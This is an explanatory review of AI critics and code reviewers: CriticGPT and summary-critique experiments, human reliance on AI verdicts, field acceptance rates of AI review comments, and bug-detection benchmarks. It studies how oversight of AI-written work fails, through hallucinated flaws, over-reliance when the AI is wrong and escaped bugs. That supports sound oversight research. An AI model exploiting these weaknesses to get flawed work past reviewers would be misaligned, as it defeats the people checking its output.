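There are other reasons for caution. Language models did this coding without human validation, and Opus 5.5 also wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the paper. Two of the three researchers belong to Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses this kind of review. Opus could reproduce many of the official fixes from memory, so its results on new private code may differ.

### Choosing a setting from the costs

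The value formula given earlier decides whether a single finding is worth reporting. To choose a setting for the whole critic, you also need to know how common flaws are. Let $M$ be the cost of accepting a flawed piece of work, $A$ the cost of rejecting a sound one and $b$ the share of work that is flawed. With recall $R$ and false-alarm rate $F$, the average cost per piece of work is

$$b(1-R)M + (1-b)FA$$

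A stricter setting raises recall by some amount $\Delta R$ and the false-alarm rate by $\Delta F$. It is worth using if

$$\frac{M}{A} > \frac{(1-b)\,\Delta F}{b\,\Delta R}$$

The table gives this minimum ratio for four of the changes described above.

| Change of setting | Extra flawed work caught | Extra sound work rejected | Minimum $M/A$ if half is flawed | Minimum $M/A$ if 5% is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
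| One check to eight, if independent | 58 points | 29 points | 0.5 | 9.3 |
| One check to eight, as Kong and colleagues measured it | 8 points | 2 points | 0.25 | 4.8 |
| Haiku 5.5, low to medium effort | 15 points | 14 points | 1.0 | 18.7 |
| Opus 5.5, low to medium effort | 20 points | 0 points | 0 | 0 |

If one change in 20 is flawed and a false alarm wastes 15 minutes of a programmer's time, moving Haiku from low to medium effort is worthwhile only if a missed flaw wastes more than about four and a half hours. But there is little reason to stop at medium, since high effort missed fewer flaws and raised fewer false alarms for less than half a cent more per review.

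The price of the reviews matters little here. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six passing Django patches is wrong. At that rate, moving Opus from medium to high effort costs about $8 for each extra wrong patch caught. That is less than an hour of a programmer's time costs, although the $8 figure is based on a single extra catch.

How much a false alarm matters depends largely on who has to deal with it. When a critic blocks a sound patch, a person has to read the complaint and overrule it. When it rejects a sound proof written by a model, the model can try again. Huang and colleagues used their checks this way, having Google's Gemini 3 Pro revise its solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad until they passed. The model's score rose from 13 to 22 out of 42, while it used about seven and a half times as many tokens. A strict setting clearly helped there, though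 on other competition problems false alarms sometimes led the model to change a correct solution into a wrong one.

For code review, Shen and colleagues expect a missed flaw to be worse than a false alarm. They recommend using a score that weights misses more heavily, and fixing both the weight and the expected share of flawed work before seeing any results. Otherwise it is easy to pick a weight afterwards that favours a preferred setting.

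## Human reviewers working with a critic

A critic that finds a real flaw can still fail to help if the reviewer dismisses the critique or also accepts a false one. Several groups have tested how people use critiques, starting with Saunders and colleagues' work on summaries.

### The 2022 summary experiment

Saunders and colleagues gave paid reviewers a question about a text and a summary that answered it, and asked them to list as many flaws in the summary as they could. The texts were longer than any in the critic's training data because the researchers expected the critic's help to matter more for longer texts.

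Each question came with three summaries. The model that also served as critic wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honest and one deliberately misleading. The flaw in the misleading summary had to be severe but slow to detect, such as contradicting a detail deep in the text. For each summary, one reviewer worked alone and another had the critic's help. A different reviewer handled each of the six resulting conditions, so that nobody saw the same text twice.

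Reviewers with help saw eight model critiques, with any duplicates removed. The critic's own helpfulness score appeared beside each critique. Reviewers could copy a critique into their own list with one click and edit it there. There was no time limit.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading summaries: reviewer found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Misleading summaries: share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
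| Misleading summaries: valid flaws per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Model summaries: reviewer found at least one flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Model summaries: average rating out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The 27% and 45% each have a standard error of about 5 points, so the gap between them is about two and a half times its own standard error. This is decent evidence of a real effect, though its size is uncertain.

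The validity check addresses the worry that reviewers may simply accept the complaints they are shown. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged every reported flaw, and the share they judged valid was almost the same with and without help. However, reviewers with help reported more flaws, so they also reported more invalid ones. Dividing the valid flaws by the valid share gives about 0.85 reported flaws per summary without help and 1.35 with it, so invalid flaws rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

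Finding the extra flaws took little additional time. In an earlier trial, reviewers found 0.74 flaws per summary in 6.3 minutes without help, 1.06 in 5.8 minutes with four critiques, and 1.31 in 6.3 minutes with eight. In the main experiment, reviewers with help took slightly longer because they had more flaws to write up.

Most of the additional flaws were minor. Reviewers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used, so they were mostly choosing critiques from a list. The task was fairly easy, taking people ten minutes at most, and the researchers warn that the result might not carry over to harder tasks.

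The paper's appendix reports a less encouraging result. Saunders and colleagues first tried to help people choose the better of two answers, using the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the ground truth. Critiques written by people made a single reviewer significantly more accurate. Critiques written by the model produced small gains that could have been noise, and the researchers dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling. RLHF mostly uses comparisons of this kind, so finding more flaws may not lead to better training labels.

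### CriticGPT alone and in a team

McAleese and colleagues tested teams of human reviewers and a critic on code. Their reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and spent around 50 minutes on each answer. Reviewers in the team condition started from a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. Other contractors then compared the finished critiques.

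Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more planted bugs than people working alone. The researchers attributed this mainly to people writing shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, and finally to the difficulty of the bugs. For both planted and natural bugs, people wrote much more comprehensive critiques with CriticGPT's help than without it, but these were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own.

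People working alone reported by far the fewest nitpicks and hallucinated flaws. Teams of people and CriticGPT reported more, CriticGPT alone reported more still, and ChatGPT reported the most. At a given level of comprehensiveness, the teams made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT alone did at any setting.

#### What the 63% figure compares

The paper's abstract reports that raters preferred model critiques to human critiques in 63% of cases on natural bugs. OpenAI's web post gives 63% as the rate at which trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. Both are correct, because the two comparisons happened to come out almost the same. The paper's appendix lists them separately, with 69% confidence intervals (about one standard error either side):

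| Comparison on natural bugs | First critique preferred | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over a person alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT over a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

The web post also claims that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure is the 60.4% in the table, so it measures which critique another contractor preferred, not how many bugs people caught.

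The table doesn't directly compare the team with CriticGPT, but the Elo formula gives a rough estimate. CriticGPT's 62.8% win rate against a person alone puts it 91 points ahead of that person, and the team's 60.4% puts it 73 points ahead. The 18-point gap implies that raters would prefer the team's critique to CriticGPT's about 47% of the time, which is a tie given the intervals. So the person's work made the critique more accurate without making raters like it more.

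#### Why teams invented fewer flaws but caught no more

When reviewers edited CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some but less often added new ones. Deleting a hallucinated flaw improves precision, but recall improves only when reviewers add flaws the critic missed, and it falls when they delete a correct comment by mistake.

Let $R$ be the critic's recall, $a$ the chance that the reviewer adds a flaw that the critic missed, and $d$ the chance that the reviewer deletes a correct report. The team's recall is

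$$R(1-d) + (1-R)\,a$$

Suppose the critic catches 80% of flaws, and the reviewer spots 10% of those it missed but wrongly deletes 5% of its correct reports. The team's recall is $0.76 + 0.02 = 78\%$, slightly below the critic's. If the reviewer also deletes half of the hallucinated flaws, the result resembles that of McAleese and colleagues' teams, which caught about as many flaws as the critic alone and reported fewer hallucinated ones.

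The reviewer raises recall only if

$$\frac{a}{d} > \frac{R}{1-R}$$

When a critic catches half of all flaws, a reviewer improves detection if the share of missed flaws they add is larger than the share of correctly reported flaws they delete. At 80% recall, the first share must be more than four times the second, and at 95%, more than 19 times. As critics improve, people will probably add less to detection and contribute mainly by throwing out false reports.

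Starting from a list may also make people search less. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), a controlled experiment with 29 developers, some reviewers worked unaided and others started from a review that looked automated and pointed to every planted issue. The unaided reviewers commented on widely varying parts of the code, while the others mostly kept to the places the review listed. This did little harm because the list was complete, but with an incomplete list the same habit would lower $a$.

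#### Where the critic did not help

McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors pairs of solutions to hard competition problems, one that passed its tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was correct. They could not run the code, and saw one critique of each solution. Critiques gave no significant improvement. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find problems hard enough for this test, and they suspect that a single critique used too little computation to find the bugs that remained.

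CriticGPT did better in the check on "flawless" ChatGPT answers described earlier, where reviewers found serious problems in 24% of the answers it flagged. Most of those tasks did not involve code, so the critic was useful outside the area it was trained on.

### When the critic is wrong

OpenAI admits in its web post that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated flaws, but it gives no rate. The best measurements come from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an assistant that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about each claim and gives verdicts. This is close to what a critic of factual writing does.

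The researchers took 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, which people had carefully labeled "accurate" or "inaccurate". They ran ten experiments, each with a different group of about 72 online workers. One group worked alone, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI assistant's output. The table gives results for the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, where its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time.

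| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no assistance |

Raters who saw the full reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right and among the worst when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also made raters significantly worse when the AI was wrong. Evidence was the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong, and the only one that raised accuracy overall. These effects appeared even though the interface warned raters in several places that the assistant could be misleading.

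Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar asymmetry on questions that ranged from doctoral-level science to spotting deception. On the questions where OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where it was wrong. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. This is weaker evidence about critics than the fact-checking study, because people saw suggested answers rather than critiques.

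Expert reviewers can also miss an AI's errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's output on teaching videos, with errors planted in some of it. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They changed their own ratings at similar rates whether the AI's output was wrong (21%) or right (17%).

Suppose a critic reports 100 flaws, of which 70 are real. At such rates, a reviewer would reject 44% of the false reports and 10% of the real ones, keeping about 17 false and 63 real. This would raise precision from 70% to 79% but discard seven real flaws, making the reviewer a useful filter, though far from a reliable one.

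#### Mistakes that reviewers share

Reviewers who see the same critique may make the same errors. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small test in which four people rated a conference paper based on the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement is what you would expect if the critique anchored all four people, but a test on one paper can't show that it did, and nobody knows which ratings were closer to the truth.

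This matters because companies often combine several raters' judgements to cancel out individual mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, individual raters without help were right 75.1% of the time, and taking the majority view raised accuracy to 80.6%. Voting helps much less when all the raters see the same false complaint. McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics may introduce new, consistent biases into the labels, which could make the trained model worse, but they did not test this.

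### Whether people still add anything

Jain and colleagues' AI judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, well above human accuracy, but combining its verdicts with human ones worked better. They sampled the AI's verdict 50 times per sentence and used the level of agreement among the samples as its confidence. When they accepted the AI's verdict at confidence above 62% and used the human majority otherwise, accuracy rose to 89.3%. On the low-confidence sentences, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time, more than ten percentage points better than the AI.

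Giving the raters evidence raised the combined figure to 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the evidence group worked later and could include people from the earlier experiments. In a third wave, practised raters with no assistance reached 82.7% individually and 90.3% combined with the AI. Evidence no longer helped them significantly, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone. Assistance that helps beginners may therefore make raters with a few hours' experience less accurate.

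The gain was much smaller in Xu and colleagues' study, where GPT-5 mini was right on 68.9% of questions and the majority answer among people was right on 49.9%. The best rule for combining the two reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points that the study lacked the statistical power to distinguish from zero. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a rule that always chose correctly between them would have reached about 78%. But the model's confidence did not identify those questions, and on the deception tasks it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

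Xu and colleagues' participants were not experts, and specialists would presumably add more on doctoral-level science. The models have also improved since both studies. People seem to help when they have knowledge the AI lacks and there is a usable signal of when to ask them. A critic that hallucinates confidently gives no such signal, which is a reason to measure a critic's calibration before deciding which of its reports people should check.

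### Setting up the review

#### When to show the critique

Reviewers can read the work and record a judgement before they see the critique, or start from the critique, as the teams in McAleese and colleagues' study did. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance. Deciding first also makes reviewers search for flaws themselves, which they must do to find any the critic missed.

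If a full review takes 50 minutes, asking reviewers to do one before every critique removes any chance of saving time. A reasonable compromise is to ask for a quick first rating on everything and a full independent review on a random sample. On work with known flaws, comparing the ratings before and after the critique shows how often it led reviewers to correct a wrong rating and how often it led them to abandon a right one. Reviewers' preferences are a poor substitute for this measurement. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at a Swedish company mostly preferred getting an AI review up front to requesting one, but that does not show that they reviewed better with it.

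Milder interventions have done less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people think harder about an AI's plan for a piece of writing. People prompted to consider the plan's assumptions were better at judging whether it contained errors than people asked what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people given no prompt. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found that developers looked longer at code they believed an AI had written, although people had written all of it. Their eye movements did not suggest a more thorough review. Telling reviewers to be careful is therefore unlikely to be enough.

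#### What each complaint should include

The fact-checking results favour showing reviewers evidence and hiding the critic's verdict and confidence. The evidence has to help them judge whether the flaw is real. CriticGPT always quotes the code it criticises but still hallucinates, because a quotation shows only where the supposed flaw is. Better evidence would be an input that makes the program fail, which the reviewer can run, or, for a factual claim, a passage from a source.

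Evidence that only helps reviewers find the relevant text helps less. When Saunders and colleagues added supporting quotations to their critiques, reviewers saved a little under a minute per summary but found no more flaws. Highlighting any text that appeared in both the critique and the passage saved almost as much time.

Hiding the critic's assessment of each flaw's severity until the reviewer has decided may also be wise, because CriticGPT sometimes overstated severity. Saunders and colleagues' reviewers saw a helpfulness score beside every critique, and the experiment cannot show whether those scores led people to accept critiques they would otherwise have rejected.

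#### Auditing what reviewers accept

McAleese and colleagues asked raters to explain their scores in writing, and had a more experienced contractor recheck a random share of each rater's critique comparisons (a median of 14%). Audits of a human and critic team can also include items with known answers. Auditors can attach a false critique to sound work to measure how often reviewers accept hallucinated flaws, and include flawed work in which the critic reported no flaws to measure how often reviewers find flaws themselves.

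The audit needs a fair number of false critiques. If reviewers accept 30% of them, the measured rate has a standard error of about 6.5 points with 50 false critiques and about 3.2 with 200. A small audit could easily miss a rise from 30% to 40%. The audit also needs repeating, because both the critic and the reviewers change. Jain and colleagues' best form of help stopped working once their raters had practised.

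A recheck that covers only accepted critiques will miss the correct ones that reviewers deleted. It should also sample the deleted critiques, especially when the critic is strong, because by the formula above each mistaken deletion is then harder to make up for.

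## AI code review in everyday development

CriticGPT's human partners were contractors who spent around 50 minutes checking each short answer. An AI code reviewer usually comments on a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase, and its reader is a programmer who wants to merge the change and move on. The reviewer may also need information from files that the change doesn't touch, or about a decision that nobody wrote down.

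### What the changed lines leave out

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected past bugs from 98 open-source projects and two very large private codebases at one company. A language model judged whether each bug was visible in the diff, the lines that the pull request added or removed. It judged that 46.1% of the bugs in the open-source projects were visible there, compared with 22.8% in the private code. To confirm the rest, a reviewer had to read other files, know the project or run the program. After adjusting for other features of the change, the odds that an AI reviewer caught a bug were about 2.6 times higher when the bug was visible in the diff.

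Intent is harder to recover than context, because often no file records it. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, advised a developer to add error handling to a new function. The developer replied that the project was still a prototype and the handling was missing on purpose, so the comment wasted the developer's time even though it was technically sound.

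Checking a comment in everyday development can also take much longer than checking one on a snippet. Trębacz, who leads OpenAI's work on its Codex reviewer, said in a talk that she had thought several times that a comment on her own code was wrong, and found only after an hour of digging that it was right. Few people will spend that long on a comment they think is wrong.

### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

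The reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is the same underlying model with extra training for review. Trębacz and colleagues found the approach behind CriticGPT unsuitable for deployment. Their main changes were to let the reviewer read the whole repository (all the project's files) and run code to check a suspected flaw before reporting it.

A change that makes a function return nothing instead of an empty list may look fine in the diff. A reviewer with repository access can search for the places that call the function and run one of them. If the program crashes, the reviewer can report where, and if it doesn't, the reviewer can drop the complaint. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 search the repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Dedicated training improved the results further.

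The training favoured precision over recall, for the reasons given earlier with the value formula. Teams can change this balance through instructions in the repository, from reporting only failures that are both critical and certain to reporting as much as possible. OpenAI trains separate critics to grade code during training, where false alarms matter less.

#### The human evaluation

OpenAI hired experienced software engineers to judge the comments that different reviewers made on recent changes to popular open-source projects. The weakest setup, GPT-5 with a default prompt and only the diff, found many high-impact problems but also raised many false alarms. The trained reviewer's comments were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant.

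The post's text gives no numbers for these differences. The two reviewers also differed in training and in what they could see, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of repository access alone. Because the engineers judged only the comments that each reviewer wrote, the evaluation provides little evidence about missed bugs. In her talk, Trębacz said that it is very hard to tell whether a comment is correct when you don't maintain the code, which is partly why OpenAI turned to evidence from deployment.

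#### The deployment figures

The reviewer now checks every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories, though it doesn't comment on all of them. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. Comments on code that Codex had written were followed by changes somewhat less often, which the next section discusses.

These figures come from the product's developer. Codex often helped programmers make the changes, so acting on a comment may have taken little effort. Reactions are optional, and Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many comments received one. They also report fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix, but give no figure and describe no comparison group. Later bug fixes are the most interesting of these measures because they depend on bugs rather than on what people thought of a comment.

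### How developers respond to AI comments

Lin and colleagues gathered 332,693 comments that CodeRabbit had left on code in 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025, and kept the 31,073 that a developer had replied to. Of these, developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, and the other 7.3% started a discussion with colleagues. The researchers labelled 297 comments by hand and used GPT-5.1 for the rest, after checking that its labels mostly agreed with theirs (a kappa of 0.74).

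The table gives the reasons for the rejections, with the last column recalculated as a share of all 31,073 comments.

| Reason for rejection | Example | Share of rejections | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported problem did not exist | A warning about an endless loop that the server already prevented | 43.3% | 24.4% |
| The developer had chosen a simpler solution on purpose | Error handling for a prototype | 23.7% | 13.3% |
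| The developer preferred the code as it was | A shorter version of a test that was already readable | 18.3% | 10.3% |
| Outside the purpose of the pull request | Styling advice on a change that only restructured a component | 10.0% | 5.7% |
| Somebody had already dealt with it | Advice to open a ticket that already existed | 4.7% | 2.6% |

CodeRabbit hallucinated the flaws in the first row despite working from a copy of the repository and a map of its dependencies. Only 10.3% of these errors came from failing to see code in other files, while 43.4% came from misreading the code under review and 43.0% from misunderstanding how the whole system was meant to work. CodeRabbit improved over the period, with the acceptance rate rising by about half a percentage point a month.

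*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, July 2026) reported higher figures for three other reviewers. The study covered 54,713 comments on 341 Python projects and counted a comment as resolved if someone on the project had marked its thread as resolved on GitHub, which hosts the code. The rate was 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex. The Codex figure is close to OpenAI's 52.7%, but the match may be chance, because marking a thread as resolved is different from changing the code.

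Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared how often projects merged pull requests after comments from AI reviewers and from people. From 3,109 pull requests written by coding agents, they selected those with review comments but no formal approval or request for changes. Projects merged 45.20% of the 281 that only AI reviewers had commented on and 68.37% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on.

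This does not show that AI review lowers the chance of a merge. Maintainers may have ignored pull requests they never intended to accept, leaving only bots to comment. A good reviewer should also stop some changes from merging, so a lower merge rate isn't necessarily worse. Chowdhury and colleagues blame noisy comments, because in 60.2% of the abandoned pull requests with only AI comments, fewer than about a third of the comments contained keywords for serious problems. But they did not run the same analysis on the merged pull requests, where the comments might have been just as noisy.

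### Why acceptance is not correctness

The studies of individual comments counted different things, which explains much of the spread in their results.

| Source | Comments included | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues (Codex) | Comments within OpenAI | The author changed the code | 52.7% |
| Lin and colleagues (CodeRabbit) | Comments that a developer replied to | The reply accepted the suggestion | 36.4% |
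| Cynthia and colleagues (Copilot) | All comments found in the sampled projects | Somebody marked the thread as resolved | 72.9% |

CodeRabbit's acceptance rate depends heavily on which comments are counted, because more than 90% of its comments received no reply. The true rate was 3.4% if developers ignored all of those comments and 94% if they silently fixed every problem the comments raised. Neither extreme is likely, but the data don't show where between them the true rate falls.

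A resolved thread is also ambiguous, because a developer can mark it as resolved after fixing the problem or just to clear an annoying comment off the screen. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in threads not marked as resolved and found that the developer had accepted the suggestion in 114 of them.

Tools also differ in the kinds of comments they make. Reports of functional defects made up 88.6% of Codex's resolved comments but 18.1% of Copilot's, which were more often about documentation or other ways to write the code. Accepting a rewording of a code comment takes a click and carries almost no risk, which may be part of why Copilot's rate is higher. Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made edit, compared with 64.6% of those that didn't. A single tool's comments also vary with the code's author. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found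 that CodeRabbit labelled 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests as suggestions to restructure code, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's.

A simple formula shows why a high acceptance rate can go with poor reviews. Let $p$ be the reviewer's precision, $a_{\text{true}}$ the chance that a developer accepts a true comment and $a_{\text{false}}$ the chance that they accept a false one. The acceptance rate is then

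$$p\,a_{\text{true}} + (1-p)\,a_{\text{false}}$$

Suppose one reviewer has 90% precision and reports awkward problems deep in the program. Developers fix half of the true problems and accept 5% of the false ones, so its acceptance rate is 45.5%. A second reviewer has 60% precision and suggests small edits. Developers accept 80% of its true comments, and 40% of its false ones because the edits are harmless, so its acceptance rate is 64%.

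Developers rejected about 24% of the CodeRabbit comments in Lin and colleagues' sample on the grounds that "no such problem exists". They rejected another 24% that were valid because they didn't want to act on them. So a 36.4% acceptance rate doesn't mean that the other 63.6% of comments were wrong. Some developers will also have been mistaken, as Trębacz was at first about her own code.

Accepting false comments may be a bigger problem when the code's author is an AI agent. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave Copilot's reviews to two Anthropic models, Haiku and Sonnet, that were working on pull requests. On five pull requests that needed no fixes, each model still edited the code in response to Copilot's comments in 12 of 15 runs. A dashboard would record those comments as accepted.

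Training a reviewer on which comments developers accept would build these errors into it. Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject, so that a tool could hide them. The best model had 68% precision and 87% recall, an F1 score of 0.76. If 56% of the test comments were rejections, as in the whole dataset, predicting "rejected" every time would score 0.72. At that rejection rate, out of every 100 comments, the filter would hide about 49 of the 56 that developers reject and about 23 of the 44 that they don't. It would also learn to hide correct findings that developers tend to dismiss.

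### Bugs that get past an AI reviewer

Acceptance rates don't measure what a reviewer failed to report. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, November 2026) measures both missed defects and the usefulness of comments. It tested nine review systems on 174 past pull requests from Python projects, each of which had introduced a defect that was later fixed. Three language models judged whether each comment identified the known defect and, if not, whether it was still a useful suggestion.

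Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78.0% of the time but found 8.1% of the known defects, while the best systems found about a third. The judges ranked the systems similarly but disagreed on the absolute levels, so the 78.0% is a rough figure. Three experienced developers who labelled a sample of comments from another system didn't agree very closely with each other either.

Yang and colleagues' October 2026 study tested newer models and also covered bugs that human reviewers had caught. It used 1,000 bugs from open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught about half of them before the merge, and the rest were found only afterward. The second group is the closest available stand-in for bugs that escape review. The AI reviewers could explore the repository and weren't told that the change contained a bug.

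| Reviewer | Bugs that people caught before merge | Bugs that people found only after merge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |

The figures are the share of bugs that appear in a reviewer's first five comments. Every model did worse on bugs that had escaped the original review, so a test made only of bugs that people caught in review will overstate how well an AI reviewer performs. The best model found 64.2% of the escaped bugs, and counting its first ten comments instead of five raised that only to 68.6%.

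Better models explain a good part of the gap between the two studies. Both teams tested GPT-5 mini, which at its best found 33.7% of the defects in Pereira and colleagues' test, almost the same share as in the table. The teams used different bugs and prompts, so the similar results could be partly due to chance.

The agents were worse at detecting bugs in larger changes and in changes that were bug fixes. On the private codebases, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute a fifth of that drop to the smaller share of bugs visible in the diff. The agents also rarely tested suspected bugs. Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. They used most of their other steps to read and search. Some failures occurred because the agents believed a misleading description of the change.

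Opus 5 and the original human reviewers together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 71.9% for Opus 5 alone. People were better at spotting problems that make code hard to maintain, and the AI reviewers were better at spotting severe bugs. The 82.1% depends on the test's design, which fixed the share of bugs caught by the human reviewers at half. The study scored only known bugs, so it doesn't show how many of the other comments were false alarms.

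Neither test counts the bugs that got past a reviewer already in daily use, and the closest measure in the field studies is the rate of follow-up fixes. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged pull requests from coding agents needed a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human pull requests. That rate reflects the agents' code after whatever review it had, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer missed the bugs or there was no reviewer.

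Many agent-written changes had little independent review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person to examine the changes was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. The share of merged agent pull requests that no person reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human ones. But whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a clean AI review can come to look like a guarantee, and a developer who merges because of one removes the last independent check.

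### What a team should log

A team that wants to know whether its own reviewer works needs records of more than accepted comments:

- every review, including those with no comments, with the size of the change, its author (a person or a particular agent) and the reviewer's model version and instructions
- what happened to each comment, with one reason from Lin and colleagues' list if the developer rejected it
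- the comments themselves as well as the verdict, because Shen and colleagues found reviewers that described a defect and still passed the patch
- whether anyone other than the developer who set the agent to work looked at the change
- bugs that people found later, traced back to the change that introduced them

Somebody who knows the code should then check a random sample of accepted and rejected comments without seeing what the author decided. This gives an estimate of precision that doesn't depend on the author's patience.

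The record of later bugs gives a rough estimate of recall. Let $C$ be the real bugs that the reviewer reported, $H$ the bugs it missed that people caught before merging and $E$ the bugs that surfaced after merging. Then

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{C}{C + H + E}$$

If the AI reviewer reports 60 bugs, people catch 20 that it missed, and another 40 are found later, its estimated recall is 60 out of 120, or 50%. True recall is probably lower, because some of the bugs it missed will not have been found yet.

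A count of later bug fixes needs a control for how active developers are overall. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that at one company, developers followed an AI-written pull request with a bug fix within seven days 5.3 percentage points more often than other pull requests. They also followed it with a new feature 4.8 points more often, and the difference between the two figures was indistinguishable from zero. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were busier in general. A team that turns on an AI reviewer can make the same comparison by checking whether later fixes fall while other follow-up work stays level.

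Most teams will see too few later fixes to tell whether the reviewer helps. If 4.5% of merged changes need a fix, a team needs about 6,000 merged changes before adopting the reviewer and 6,000 after to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall to 3.5%. Yang and colleagues recommend a quicker test, in which the team collects bugs from its own history and runs the reviewer on the changes that introduced them. With 100 such bugs, a measured catch rate of 64% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a good reviewer from a poor one. The test is worth repeating whenever the model changes, since newer models sometimes missed bugs that older ones had caught.

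## Models criticising their own output

AI agents now write many of the pull requests that AI reviewers read, and sometimes the same model writes and reviews the code. Saunders and colleagues argue that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one, so a model may catch its own errors on a second look even though it made them. But a better model also writes more convincing answers, whose flaws are harder to find, so self-review stays useful only if the model's skill as a critic keeps pace.

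### Better critics and harder answers

In 2022 Saunders and colleagues had models of five different strengths summarise texts and then criticise their own summaries. People found nothing to criticise in under 15% of the weakest models' summaries, compared with over 30% of the strongest models'. Even when people did find a flaw, summaries from stronger models were harder for a given critic to criticise. Still, stronger models more often wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries, so in this experiment skill at criticising grew faster than the difficulty of criticising the summaries.

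Saunders and colleagues see no strong reason to think this trend is fundamental. It was less clear on tasks that a program could check, such as adding six-digit numbers or alphabetizing words. Their models also learned by imitation, and the researchers don't know whether the trend would survive reinforcement learning of both author and critic, which is now the usual way to train a strong model. People also decided which summaries had flaws, so an error they overlooked didn't count against the critic.

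### Telling that an answer is poor and saying why

To compare a model's skill at judging answers with its skill at critiquing them, Saunders and colleagues put each to the same use, getting a better answer out of the model:

- **Generating (G):** the model writes one answer.
- **Discriminating (D):** the model writes two answers and keeps the one that it rates less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critiquing (C):** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the milder critique wins. On tasks with a known answer, a program replaces the person.

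The GD gap is how much better the answers chosen by D are than those from G. The GC gap compares C's choices with G's answers in the same way, and the CD gap compares D's choices with C's.

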